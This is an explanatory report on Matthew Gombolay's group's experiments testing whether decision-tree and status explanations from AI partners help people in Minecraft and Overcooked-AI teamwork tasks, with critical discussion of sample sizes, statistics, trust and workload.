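# Matthew Gombolay's research on whether explainable AI helps human-machine teams

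## What are explanations meant to add to a human-machine team?

Explainable AI (xAI) is a family of methods that show people how or why an AI system makes its decisions. Much of the research concerns systems that classify things or give advice. For example, an explanation might mark the region of a medical image that most influenced a program's label. Some researchers have asked whether explanations could also help people work with robots and software agents, which increasingly share tasks with them. A person might coordinate better with such a partner if it could show what it is doing and why. Matthew Gombolay's group at Georgia Tech has run a series of experiments with human participants to test whether people do.

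Matthew Gombolay's Georgia Tech faculty page lists him as an associate professor of interactive computing who worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, before he joined the university. Georgia Tech also names him as founder and director of its Cognitive Optimization and Relational (CORE) Robotics Laboratory. The laboratory's best-known study of explanations is *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, by Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Rohan Paleja, then Gombolay's doctoral student, led the work, and Gombolay was senior author. The study later became a chapter of Paleja's 2023 dissertation, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration*. In the study, short explanations sped up novices, but explanations slowed experts down.

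Gombolay writes in *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* (2024) that interpretability matters most in safety-critical settings, because there "humans must inspect and simulate the inner workings of robots." Simulating a robot here means working out in one's head what it will do. Researchers use "simulatability" to mean how well people can do this with a given model.

### A policy that a person can read

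An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In many robots that learn, the policy is a neural network, which uses a great many numerical weights to turn sensor readings into an action. Nobody can read the rule from the weights, so the network is a black-box model. In an interpretable, or white-box, model, a person can read the actual decision rules. Some xAI methods approximate what a black box is doing, and the approximation may be wrong. Others show people a white-box model, so the explanation is the policy itself.

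The white-box model in the 2021 study is a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no tests. The robot starts at the top, checks one fact about the world, follows the branch for the answer, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf, an endpoint that specifies an action. The tree's depth is the number of tests from top to leaf. The tree below, invented for this report, has a depth of two and four leaves, and is for a robot that gathers wood and stone while a person builds a hut.

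| Does the chest hold fewer than 10 pieces of wood? | Second test | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Robot has an axe | Chop wood |
| Yes | Robot has no axe | Make an axe |
| No | Chest holds fewer than 8 stones | Mine stone |
| No | Chest holds 8 stones or more | Make planks |

Suppose the chest holds 4 pieces of wood and the robot has an axe. The robot takes the "yes" branch because there are fewer than 10 pieces of wood, then chops wood because it has an axe. A status explanation of this decision is a short phrase on the person's screen, such as "Chopping wood." A decision-tree explanation shows the whole tree with the current branch highlighted.

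The tree supports inferences that the phrase does not. If the person adds 6 more pieces of wood to the chest, the total reaches 10, which changes the result of the top test, and the robot will start making planks because there are plenty of stones. Someone who wants the robot to mine stone can work backwards. The chest must hold at least 10 pieces of wood and at most 7 stones, so the person has to add 6 pieces of wood and remove 13 stones. With only the phrase, a person would have to watch the robot for a long time to guess any of this. But the tree takes longer to understand than the phrase, which can be read at a glance.

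Paleja and colleagues gave their cobot (short for "collaborative robot," a term that also covers virtual agents) two trees of this size. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other chose the cobot's action based on that. The status version showed phrases such as "Chop Birch Wood" for the cobot and "Human is Building" for the person. The researchers wrote the trees by hand to stand in for trees a machine could learn. Gombolay explains that such trees are hard to learn because modern training adjusts a model's numbers a little at a time in whatever direction improves the result, and a tree of sharp yes-or-no tests provides no such direction. His group has developed smoothed versions of trees to get around this.

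How easily people can understand a decision tree depends largely on its size. Each extra level can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth ten may have 1,024 of them. Any single decision still takes only ten tests, but no one could hold the whole policy in mind. Sanneman and Shah (2022) point out in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* that a white-box model can be too complex for its users to grasp.

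### Three levels of awareness

To test whether an explanation improves understanding, researchers need a measurable definition of understanding. The 2021 study uses situational awareness (SA), a concept from human factors, the study of how people perform with machines. SA is a person's grasp of a situation. Mica Endsley's account of it, the most widely used, divides it into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next.

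Two people cooking together rely on all three. You perceive that your partner has taken the cream out of the fridge. You comprehend from the cream and the nearly finished pasta that the sauce is under way. You project that your partner will want the front burner in a minute, so you move your pan, which you wouldn't have known to do from perception alone.

Sanneman and Shah apply the levels to machines with the example of an engineer who monitors a rover on another planet. The engineer needs to know the rover's current battery level, how much power it needs to reach the next site, and whether it has enough to get there and carry out its task. They sort explanations by the same levels. Explanations for perception cover what a system did or is doing, those for comprehension cover why, and those for projection cover what it will do next or would do if circumstances changed.

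The 2021 study treats the status phrase as support for comprehension and the tree as support for both comprehension and projection. Under Sanneman and Shah's scheme, however, "Chop Birch Wood" belongs with perception because it only states what the cobot is doing. The phrase hints at a reason when read alongside "Human is Building," since the cobot fetches materials while the person builds, but the person has to make that connection. The label "comprehension" therefore describes what the researchers expected people to get from the phrase more than what the phrase contains.

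### Why a new partner might need to explain itself

People who work well together have usually built up a shared mental model through practice. This model consists of common expectations about the team's strategy, who does what, and how each person's actions will turn out. In ad hoc teaming, partners have not practiced together and do not know each other's strategies. If robots became widely available, human-robot teamwork would mostly be ad hoc, because robots would constantly work with new people in new places.

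Paleja and colleagues reasoned from research on human teams. Psychologists who study joint action hold that people coordinate by sharing representations of the task, predicting what the other will do, and adjusting their own actions to match. A person who cannot predict a cobot must keep watching it, which is tedious and takes time from the work. Some engineers had made robots move more expressively to show their intentions, but exaggerated movements can make a robot worse at its job. Others had people and robots train together beforehand, which doesn't help someone who has to start work immediately. An explanation on a screen requires neither exaggerated movement nor prior training, and in principle it could give a newcomer the mental model that teammates otherwise build over weeks.

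Explanations may also help people catch a machine's mistakes. Sanneman and Shah imagine an imaging system that becomes more accurate by becoming harder to understand. If doctors then miss more of its mistakes, the doctor and the system together may do worse, even though the system on its own has improved. Watching a machine is also a poor substitute for seeing its rules. Gombolay cites an experiment in which people tried to correct a robot with a black-box model, going only by its attempts at the task, and got worse at teaching it.

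Some earlier evidence supported this. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for the US military, cites an experiment by Mercado and colleagues on people who had to decide when to rely on an intelligent agent. When the display included the agent's reasoning, correct use of the agent rose by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. But in fast, pressured work, the review's committee expected explanations mainly to improve people's mental models for later occasions, while decisions in the moment would depend on a plain real-time display of what the system is doing. On that view, a phrase might help during a task, while a full tree would help mostly before or after it.

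### From explanation to safety

The larger hope is that explanations make collaboration safe. A seminar abstract by Gombolay, Oregon State University's *Value Alignment and Safety via Interactive and Explainable Human-Robot Learning*, presents explainable robot learning as a way to align robots with human values and verify what they have learned. In an earlier paper on self-driving cars, Paleja, Niu and colleagues, in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, argued that policies nobody can interpret are hard to deploy in a field where lives and legal liability are at stake. For a human-machine team, the reasoning runs in a chain:

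explanation → understanding → better teamwork and well-calibrated trust → safer collaboration

Each arrow is a separate claim about people. An accurate explanation may not improve its reader's understanding, because the reader is busy, finds it too long, or never looks at it. Better understanding may also not improve performance. A builder may know exactly what the robot will fetch next and still be slow at laying planks, or may spend more time learning this than the knowledge saves. Sanneman and Shah treat awareness as necessary but not sufficient for good teamwork, and they recommend measuring awareness, workload, trust and team performance separately.

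*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports experiments with models that make decisions using concepts a person can recognize and correct. The models were easier to interpret, and people trusted them more. When people corrected the concepts, the concepts became more accurate but the final answers barely improved, apparently because the people and the models relied on different concepts. Laypeople also came to trust the models too much.

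More trust is not always better, because people who trust a machine too much rely on it where it fails. They can also trust it too little and ignore it where it works. Calibrated trust matches what a system can do. Gombolay made this distinction in 2023, when he told Georgia Tech's news service that impressive robots often fail to inspire "the appropriate level of trust." The National Academies report cites studies in which explanations led people to over-rely on automation even when the explanations held no useful new information. Higher trust reported on a questionnaire after an explanation is therefore weak evidence for the chain. Better evidence would show trust rising when the system is right and falling when it is wrong.

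The link to safety is the hardest to test, since accidents are rare and nobody wants to stage them. Work on a self-driving car, published in September 2026, comes closer to testing it than most. Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the company Motional added a module that explains the car's decisions through concepts such as "close to cyclist." MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how the car kept stopping for a cyclist on a test track, which led the safety driver to assume that it had detected the cyclist. In fact, it had not, and the emergency brake was cutting in at the last moment to prevent a collision. With the explanation, the driver could see this and would know to slow down or take over earlier next time.

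This is a clear example of how an explanation could prevent a crash, but the researchers measured how well people predicted the car's behavior. Safety drivers on the track and a larger group of people in online simulations made better predictions with explanations than without. Safer driving remains a longer-term hope.

### What earlier studies had left open

In most experiments on explanations before 2021, an AI system recommended an answer to a classification problem, the participant accepted or rejected it, and the researchers recorded accuracy, trust or reliance. The problem did not change while the participant read the explanation. Anderson and colleagues had explained an agent's play in a real-time strategy game, but their participants only watched while the agent made all the decisions.

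Paleja and colleagues wanted to know what happens when both partners act. The cobot's choices then depend partly on the person's, and each action by either one changes the situation, so the highlighted branch of the tree keeps changing. The person has to work out how the cobot behaves while doing their own job, and studying the explanation takes time away from that job. Earlier work on robots that describe their experiences or explain their failures had not measured this lost time.

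Paleja and colleagues go somewhat too far in their abstract when they write that nobody had yet characterized the usefulness of xAI in human-machine teams. Human factors researchers, including Mercado and colleagues, had been testing displays of an agent's reasoning for years, often in military scenarios. The narrower claim that none of the studies they reviewed had given people their partner's complete policy in a readable form holds up better.

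## Did explanations help novices and experts in the 2021 experiments?

Paleja and colleagues ran two experiments in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. In Study 1, people watched a person and a cobot play together and answered questions about what was going on. In Study 2, people worked with the cobot to build a house as fast as they could.

### The house and the cobot

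The player and the cobot have to build a four-level house. The paper puts the total at 89 objects, but the parts that Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues list in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming Supplmentary* add up to 87: 16 birch planks, 18 jungle planks, 16 andesite blocks, 18 cobblestone blocks, 10 fence pieces, 5 stairs, 2 doors and 2 gates. The player has to craft the fence pieces, stairs, doors and gates from wood. Colored blocks on the ground mark where everything goes.

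The cobot can chop both kinds of wood, mine both kinds of stone, and craft planks, sticks, axes and pickaxes. The player can gather and craft too, but only the player can place the blocks of the house, so an efficient team has the player building while the cobot keeps a shared chest full. Players are free to ignore the cobot and fetch everything themselves.

There is no chat. The cobot can access the player's location, materials and approximate activity, and the player sees the game from the cobot's point of view in a second window. This window stayed on the screen in the "no explanation" condition, so people in that group could still watch the cobot.

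The cobot repeats a loop in which it infers what the player is doing, picks an action, carries it out, and puts its spare materials and tools in the chest. If it gets stuck or takes more than nine seconds to reach something, it teleports there. The tree that infers the player's activity stays the same for the whole game, while the tree that picks the action changes over five phases as the house is built. Each tree has only four leaves, but a player who wants to follow the cobot's whole policy has to read a new action tree in every phase.

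The researchers tuned the trees' thresholds in a pilot with 30 people to make the cobot highly collaborative. That probably made it harder for explanations to help, because a cobot that already acts sensibly leaves less room for improvement.

### Study 1: what people understood while watching

Paleja and colleagues recruited 48 people aged 18 to 58, with an average age under 22. Each watched three episodes of about ten minutes in random order: one with no explanation, one with the status explanation and one with the decision-tree explanation. A quiz interrupted the game every two minutes.

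The quiz follows a standard method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops a simulation, blanks the screen, and asks factual questions about what was happening, so people have to answer from their mental picture of the situation. Here, participants got three multiple-choice questions for each level of situational awareness, drawn from a longer list.

| Level | Sample question, paraphrased | Result compared with no explanation |
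|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the robot doing now? | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | True or false: under its current strategy, the robot could chop birch wood | Better with the status phrase (p < 0.05) and with the tree (p < 0.001) |
| Projection | The chest holds 10 pieces of wood. What could you do to make the robot chop more? | Better with the tree (p < 0.05); no significant gain reported for the phrase |

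The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the displays had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Comprehension differed significantly across the three displays (χ²(2) = 34.2, p < 0.001), as did projection (F(2, 94) = 4.01, p < 0.05). Comprehension was also higher with the tree than with the phrase (p < 0.05), a result that appears only in the supplement.

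The null result on perception is poor evidence about whether the status phrase helps people notice what their partner is doing. Only two of the 12 perception questions in the supplement ask what the player or the robot is doing, which is what the phrase shows. The other 10 ask for quantities that the phrase doesn't show, such as how much stone is in the chest or how many planks are on the house.

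All 17 comprehension questions are true-or-false. Eight are about whether the robot could take some action under its current strategy, and nine are about which facts it uses to decide. The tree displays the answers to both kinds of question, so the large gain in comprehension partly shows that people can remember what was displayed. Still, someone who remembers which facts the robot uses knows something useful about it.

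Projection is the harder test because viewers have to work backwards through the tree to say how they could get the robot to chop wood. They did this better when they had seen the tree, but the gain was modest. Once differences between people are set aside, the choice of display accounts for about 8% of the variation in projection scores, by a standard calculation from the published F value.

### Study 2: how fast people built

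Paleja and colleagues measured performance in Study 2 by how long each team took to finish the house. They left out the quizzes every two minutes because these would have disrupted the timed task. The 30 participants were aged 18 to 23, and each had played at least 20 hours of Minecraft. They began with a tutorial, and the researchers could dismiss anyone who needed more than ten minutes to complete it. Each participant then built the whole house alone while the cobot stood idle.

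After that, each participant built the house three more times with the cobot, once under each display, in random order. The researchers told participants they would meet three different cobots, but all three ran the same program, which the researchers revealed at the end. Before each build, participants watched a 30-second video about the display. If the display included an explanation, they also got a written guide to it. The guide to the tree included questions to check that they could read the tree.

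The experiment also varied how much of the cobot's policy people saw. Fifteen participants saw both what the cobot inferred about them and how it chose its own action, while the other 15 saw only how it chose its action. With the tree display, the first group saw two trees and the second saw one.

The researchers found two clusters in the solo build times. They called the 13 slower builders "novices" and the 17 faster ones "experts." Solo speed strongly predicted how fast someone built with the cobot (F(1, 26) = 23.5, p < 0.001).

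The display significantly affected novices' times (F(2, 22) = 4.67, p < 0.05). They finished faster with the status phrase than with either no explanation or the tree (p < 0.05 for both). They were not significantly faster with the tree than with no explanation, even though participants in Study 1 had learned the most from the tree.

Experts were slower with explanations than without (t(33) = 2.09, p < 0.05). This comparison combines the phrase and the tree, so it doesn't show whether both slowed experts down or mainly the tree did. Experts who saw both parts of the policy also took longer than experts who saw only the cobot's choice of action (F(1, 15) = 5.27, p < 0.05), which fits the researchers' suspicion that the display was a distraction. For novices, the amount of information made no significant difference.

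The paper gives no figures in minutes for how much time the explanations saved or added. Its graphs plot how build times differed from the no-explanation condition, and its text reports only test statistics. Paleja repeats the study in the dissertation without adding average times. The text shows that the phrase helped novices, but not whether it saved them thirty seconds or five minutes, which is a serious gap for anyone deciding whether to put such a display in a workplace.

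### What people thought of the cobot

After each build, participants filled in questionnaires about the cobot, the team and the workload. Novices and experts gave similar ratings, so Paleja and colleagues report them together. People rated the cobot with the tree as more intelligent than the one with no explanation, and as having better qualities as a teammate. They also felt closer to it and reported a better working alliance, meaning a stronger sense of working together toward shared goals. The status phrase raised only the feeling of closeness.

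People liked working with the tree best, but it didn't help anyone build faster. Only the phrase did that, and it barely changed what people thought of their partner. Someone who evaluated these displays by questionnaire alone would therefore have chosen the tree for everyone.

The cobot also ran the same program in all three builds. Its behavior could vary between builds because it reacts to the player, but its abilities did not change. If people thought it was more intelligent when they could see its tree, that was most likely because the tree looked intelligent.

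Paleja and colleagues report in their results section that trust rose only among the 15 people who saw the cobot's choice of action without its inference about them (F(2, 28) = 3.55, p < 0.05). The same group gave higher scores for improvement. People who saw more of the policy did not report a significant gain in trust, which does not fit well with the idea that transparency builds trust. The paper's discussion section makes a broader claim, that all users found the cobot with the tree more trustworthy.

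Paleja and colleagues found no significant differences in ratings of team fluency, the cobot's contribution, its likability, or workload. Because the study used ten scales, one or two of the positive results could be due to chance. The result for teammate qualities (F(2, 56) = 3.16) is almost exactly at the threshold for significance, while the result for closeness (F(2, 56) = 7.29, p < 0.01) is much stronger.

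### How strong is the evidence?

The claim that explanations help novices and hurt experts is based on 13 novices and 17 experts. The comparison between experts who saw more and less of the policy has even weaker support, because it splits those 17 into smaller groups and compares different people with each other. In groups this small, one or two unusually slow builders can change the average considerably.

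The main test on experts also seems to count each expert twice. Seventeen experts each built twice with an explanation, which makes 34 builds, and a test on 34 separate values would have the 33 degrees of freedom that the paper reports. Two builds by the same person are not independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value implies. Even at face value, the p-value is about 0.04, only just under the significance threshold.

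The researchers split participants into novices and experts after looking at the data. This is risky because there are many ways to divide 30 people, and some will produce a striking difference by chance. In the split's favor, it uses solo build times from before anyone had seen an explanation, and those times clearly measure something that matters for the task. But Paleja and colleagues tested each group separately and report no direct test of whether explanations affected the two groups differently. A new experiment with the dividing line fixed in advance would be much more convincing.

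"Expert" here means fast at Minecraft, not knowledgeable about AI, decision trees or this particular cobot. The "novices" had all played for at least 20 hours, passed the tutorial and already built the same house once. We can therefore infer little from the results about complete beginners, or about engineers who read decision trees for a living but have never played Minecraft.

Every participant worked with the same cobot three times, so what they learned in one build could carry over to the next. Someone who got the tree first and no explanation last may still have remembered how the cobot behaves, which would make the no-explanation condition look better than it would for a newcomer. Telling participants that they were working with three different cobots may have discouraged this, and randomizing the order spread the effect across the conditions, but neither removed it. Strictly speaking,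 only the first build was ad hoc teaming.

The link between the two studies is also weaker than the paper's labels imply. Paleja and colleagues label the displays in Study 2 by the levels of awareness they had supported in Study 1. But people in Study 1 were watching with nothing else to do, and nobody measured awareness in Study 2. The build times therefore can't show whether the experts understood the cobot better with the tree and were slower anyway, or hardly looked at the tree.

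Every explanation in both studies was accurate, because the researchers wrote the policy by hand and displayed it directly. The experiments therefore cannot show what people do when an explanation is wrong, or when a correct explanation reveals that the cobot is about to make a mistake. Paleja and colleagues list over-compliance as a possible harm of xAI in the checklist that accompanies the paper, but they did not design either study to detect it.

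The authors note that their findings may apply only to teams with a similar division of labor, because the cobot and the player had different abilities. They also note that the studies covered just two kinds of explanation and did not vary their size, for example by making the tree deeper or the phrase more specific. In the dissertation, Paleja adds that participants in the group's studies were mostly university students, and that people may perceive a physical robot differently from a simulated one.

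The samples may have been small partly because the experiments were hard to run. In *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025), Gu, Siu and colleagues, including Paleja, call the 2021 software cumbersome to set up and hard to scale. They rebuilt the house-building task to run in a web browser, so participants can join from their own computers with little or no setup. That would make a larger repeat of Study 2 much easier to run.

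Later experiments by other researchers only partly test the 2021 findings. Zhou (2023), in *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation*, sorted 42 people by gaming expertise and gave them a simulated search-and-rescue task with an agent whose explanations were either brief or detailed. Zhou found no evidence that matching the amount of detail to people's expertise improved their experience. This counts somewhat against the idea that novices and experts need different explanations. The experiment didn't test whether experts do better without explanations, since both versions of the agent gave them.

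*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) includes a group without explanations. That group tended to perform better by about half a standard deviation, in the same direction as the 2021 result for experts, but the difference was not significant (t(36) = -1.53, p = 0.136). People in all groups improved with practice and reached similar peaks, and those who heard spoken explanations improved fastest. If explanations mainly help people learn how a partner behaves, one build per display gives little time to see the benefit. Paleja similarly warns in the dissertation that an experiment with too few rounds could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that an explanation is useless.

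## Why can an accurate explanation fail to improve teamwork?

The explanations in the 2021 experiments were accurate, and people who watched the game with the decision tree understood the cobot better. Experts still built more slowly with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues suggest that reading the display distracted experts more than it helped them. The explanation appeared below the game, so players had to look away from the house to read it. Experts probably gained little from it, because the researchers had tuned the cobot to be cooperative and a skilled player could already predict most of what it did.

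The researchers call this a hypothesis in the paper's discussion section, but in the abstract they say their results indicate it. The hypothesis is that experts gave attention to the display and had little to learn from it, but Study 2 didn't directly measure either part.

### Did the display overload people?

The study's closest measure of overload is the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which participants rated their workload after each build. If the decision tree had overloaded them, their ratings should have gone up. Paleja and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between the displays, or between people who saw more and less of the cobot's policy.

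This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. The workload scale's reliability, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.68, the lowest of the nine values in the supplement. Alpha is closer to 1 when people's answers to the different questions on a scale rise and fall together, and researchers often look for at least 0.7. A noisy scale can miss a real difference. The researchers also report the ratings of novices and experts together, which could hide an increase among the 17 experts. And people can keep their workload steady by slowing down. An expert who stops laying planks to read a tree will finish later but won't necessarily feel busier.

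The paper does not show that experts lost situational awareness, since Study 2 did not measure it. The claim that explanations took up their attention is an inference from build times.

The build times could also reflect players using the explanation slowly rather than being distracted by it. A player who can see the tree might test it, for example by walking over to the stone to see whether the cobot changes course, or might rearrange the chest to steer the cobot. Experts who saw two trees were slower than experts who saw one, but that fits both possibilities, because two trees give players more to read and more to test. An eye tracker, or a record of when players stood still, would help to tell them apart.

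### An experiment with reading time between rounds

A later experiment by the group removed the conflict between reading and playing. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 people aged 18 to 32 to play Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share one score and make and deliver as many soups as they can. Participants who could see their partner's decision tree studied it between rounds.

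The game used two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the cooks, so they have to pass things across. In Optional Collaboration, each cook can work alone, but the scoring rewards cooks who share, because a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns 50 points and a soup with one ingredient earns 30. Both cooks move at the same time, so the AI cannot raise the score just by moving faster.

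Each participant played four rounds in each kitchen, and the researchers told them to aim for their best score in the fourth. Ten people played in each of five conditions:

| Group | Partner | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Decision tree | The person could change the tree, then looked at the result |
| Retraining | Decision tree | The AI retrained itself for five minutes, then the person looked at its tree |
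| Visible tree | Decision tree that never changed | The person looked at the tree |
| Hidden tree | The same unchanging tree | The person took a break and never saw the tree |
| Neural network | Neural network that never changed | The person took a break |

People in the editing group could add or remove tests, change the facts a test checked, and change the actions at the leaves. Their trees could have up to 16 leaves, and they had no time limit. In the retraining group, the AI built a model of how the person had just played and trained with that model. It kept its old policy if the new one did worse in simulation.

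Comparing the visible-tree and hidden-tree groups is the cleanest test of an explanation's effect, because both groups had the same partner but only one could see how that partner made decisions.

### How the trees learned to cook

In 2021, the researchers wrote the cobot's trees by hand. This time they trained the trees with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to favor those that earn more points. They trained each tree alongside a second AI that stood in for the person.

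To make the tree trainable, each test starts out as a smooth function:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of facts about the kitchen, w sets how much each fact counts, b is the threshold, and α controls how sharply the answer y moves from 0 to 1. When the agent acts, each test uses a single fact and rounds its answer to yes or no. During training, the program ignores the rounding so that it can still calculate which small adjustments would help.

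Large trees learned better than small ones, but they are hard for people to read. Paleja and colleagues therefore trained trees with 256 leaves and then pruned them. Their program removes branches that the agent can never reach. For example, if one test has established that a pot is full, a later check for a full pot on the same branch can have only one result, so the program can delete it. This pruning doesn't change the agent's behavior. The finished trees had two leaves in Forced Coordination and three in Optional Collaboration.

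Each leaf holds a set of probabilities, and the agent picks its action at random according to them, so even someone who had memorized the tree could not always predict the next move. Trees with one fixed action per leaf did not perform as well.

### Seeing the tree did not raise scores

The main analysis compares the best score that each person reached in a kitchen across the four rounds.

| Comparison | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
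|---|---|---|
| Visible tree and hidden tree | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Editing and visible tree | No significant difference | Editing better (p < 0.05) |
| Editing and hidden tree | No significant difference | Editing better (p < 0.05) |
| Neural network and visible tree | Network better (p < 0.01) | Network better (p < 0.001) |
| Neural network and hidden tree | Network better (p < 0.05) | Network better (p < 0.001) |
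| Neural network and editing | Network better (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |

Paleja and colleagues conclude that interpretability alone "did not provide any direct objective benefits." Editing the tree was better than only seeing it in just one of the two kitchens. The advantage also shrinks in a separate analysis of the fourth round, when people were trying for their best score. In that round, the editing group did significantly better than the visible-tree group in Optional Collaboration, but the researchers report no significant advantage over the hidden-tree group.

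The neural network did best overall, but it was also the stronger player from the start. In simulated games with AI partners, it averaged 403 points in Forced Coordination, compared with 315 for the tree, and 295 in Optional Collaboration, compared with 171. Paleja and colleagues name this difference as a confound in their conference slides. People may simply work better with a partner that plays well, so the network's lead doesn't show that they work better with one whose rules they can't read.

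None of the trained agents played especially well in Optional Collaboration. For comparison, the researchers wrote two simple sets of rules for pairs of scripted cooks. Cooks who worked separately scored 306, and cooks who shared ingredients scored 408. Both trained agents scored below 306 in simulation, and teams with a human member scored well below 408. The researchers call this a "critical, negative result" for methods that learn to cooperate.

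### What could explain the missing benefit?

People read the trees between rounds, so distraction during play cannot explain why seeing them didn't help. At most, some players may have been trying to remember a tree while they cooked.

One likely reason is that there was little to learn. A two-leaf tree contains a single yes-or-no test, and someone who plays four rounds with the agent may work out most of its behavior without seeing the tree. This resembles the second half of the 2021 hypothesis, that people gain little from an explanation of a partner they can already predict.

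People may also have understood their partner without being able to do much about it. The researchers give an example with an agent that another group had trained for Overcooked-AI. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the human player tried to pass ingredients across a central counter, which saves walking. The agent had not learned this strategy and froze for about 80% of the remaining game, and the team scored 0. When the player switched to the agent's usual approach, with each cook working separately, the team scored 40. Knowing how the agent behaved helped the player avoid a score of 0, but the agent still could not take part in the better strategy.

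The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from seeing the tree. With ten people per group, a standard calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. But there was no sign of a benefit in Forced Coordination, where the neural network's lead was statistically clearer over the visible-tree group than over the hidden-tree group.

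The 2024 results are also consistent with the distraction hypothesis for the 2021 results. Seeing the tree did no measurable harm when people could read it while the game was stopped, as the hypothesis would predict. But the game, the size of the trees and the participants had also changed, and a moderate harm would have been as hard to detect as a benefit. Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX after every round. These ratings might have helped test the hypothesis, but Paleja and colleagues report no results from them.

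### Is it the reading or the editing that helps?

In Optional Collaboration, the editing and retraining groups improved significantly between the first round and the fourth (p < 0.01 for both). The other groups did not, and no group improved significantly in Forced Coordination. The researchers point out that both improving groups had a readable partner whose policy could change. No group had a black-box partner that changed, so the experiment can't show how much readability contributed.

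The advantage of editing is ambiguous in the same way, because editing a tree requires a person to understand it but also changes how the agent behaves. Expanding a tree from three leaves to 16, for example, can give the agent new abilities. To isolate the value of reading the rules, researchers could add a group that gives a black-box agent simple orders, such as "pass me tomatoes," without seeing its policy.

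*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, describes evidence that people who correct an AI's policy perform better and have a lower workload than people who control everything manually. This evidence supports sharing control with an AI, but it doesn't show that people need to read the AI's rules to correct it.

Some people in the 2024 experiment were not comfortable using the editor. Its average usability score was 58, with a standard deviation of 28. Some people rated it above 75 and others below 35. People who were more familiar with decision trees improved more in Optional Collaboration (p < 0.01) and scored higher in the fourth round. Gaming experience made no significant difference to fourth-round scores.

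The fourth-round analysis covers all five groups, and 20 of the 50 participants never saw a tree, so familiarity with trees may partly reflect something else, such as experience with programming. The analysis therefore doesn't establish that skill at reading trees matters more than skill at games, or that the 2021 study sorted people by the wrong kind of expertise. Most of the participants were engineering students, so the experiment gives little evidence of how a nurse or a warehouse worker would manage with the editor.

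The questionnaire results also differ from those of 2021, when people preferred the cobot with the tree even though it didn't help them build faster. In 2024, people mostly gave better ratings to partners that helped them score. In Optional Collaboration, they trusted the neural network more than the hidden tree (p < 0.05), and their ratings of the neural network and the editable tree did not differ significantly. The results may have changed because each person in 2021 tried all three displays and could compare them, while each person in 2024 had only one kind of partner.

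### The researchers' case for white-box partners

Paleja and colleagues start the 2024 paper from the position that successful real-world teaming is "not feasible without the use of white-box methods," especially in safety-critical work such as healthcare and manufacturing, although their own best-performing partner was a black box. They acknowledge that neural networks are easier to train and led to better team performance, but that people can inspect and change decision trees.

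They reply that better training methods may close the gap by producing trees that start out as strong as neural networks, which people could then improve further. The editing group's results offer some support for this. The group started with a tree that scored 124 points less than the neural network in simulation, but it did not do significantly worse than the neural-network group in Optional Collaboration. In Forced Coordination, several people who edited their trees beat the neural-network group's best individual score in the third and fourth rounds, although the editing group as a whole did much worse.

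Better training would solve only part of the problem, though. It could remove the trees' disadvantage compared with neural networks, but seeing a tree brought no measurable benefit over working with an equally strong hidden one. A more capable tree might be more worth reading because it would contain more that a person could not guess, but it would probably also be larger. The researchers expect more complex tasks to need bigger trees, which people will need more time to understand.

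A game score is also a poor test of whether safety-critical work needs readable policies. A hospital might accept a slower robot if staff could check its rules before it moved a patient. The 2024 results don't rule out that argument, but they don't support the claim that teamwork is infeasible without white-box methods, since people in this game teamed up with a black box and did better.

### What have other researchers found about workload and expertise?

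An explanation may work better if it leaves some things out. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* argues this on theoretical grounds. A pilot benefits from knowing why a system recommends something, what it will do next and how uncertain it is, but a system that discloses everything can add to the pilot's workload. The 2021 tree comes close to full disclosure because it displayed every rule the cobot was using at the time, including those irrelevant to its current action.

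To test the distraction hypothesis properly, researchers need to measure awareness, workload and performance in the same task. Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) do this in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, which compares types of explanation in a changing spaceflight simulation. They also look at trust and which explanations people prefer. Researchers can use this design to check whether an explanation that slows people down also raises their workload or improves their awareness.

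Zhou's 2023 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology addresses expertise most directly. Zhou started from research suggesting that expert gamers have better attention and perception, which would let them take in more detail. Paleja and colleagues suggested in 2021 that experts gain less from detail because they need it less. Both could be true, since people may easily absorb information they don't need. Zhou judged expertise by how often people played games and how well they did in a practice task, and found no benefit from matching the amount of detail to expertise. But people who reported a higher workload were less satisfied with the explanations. This may mean that explanations are less welcome when people are busy, or that people who struggle with a task are less happy with everything about it.

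## Do explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes?

In Minecraft and Overcooked, a poor partner slowed the team down or lost it points. When an AI gives advice, the risk is instead that a person acts on bad advice and causes harm. The person is a safeguard only if they reject the AI's wrong suggestions and still accept its right ones. Accepting wrong advice is called inappropriate compliance, and a tendency to accept it is called over-reliance.

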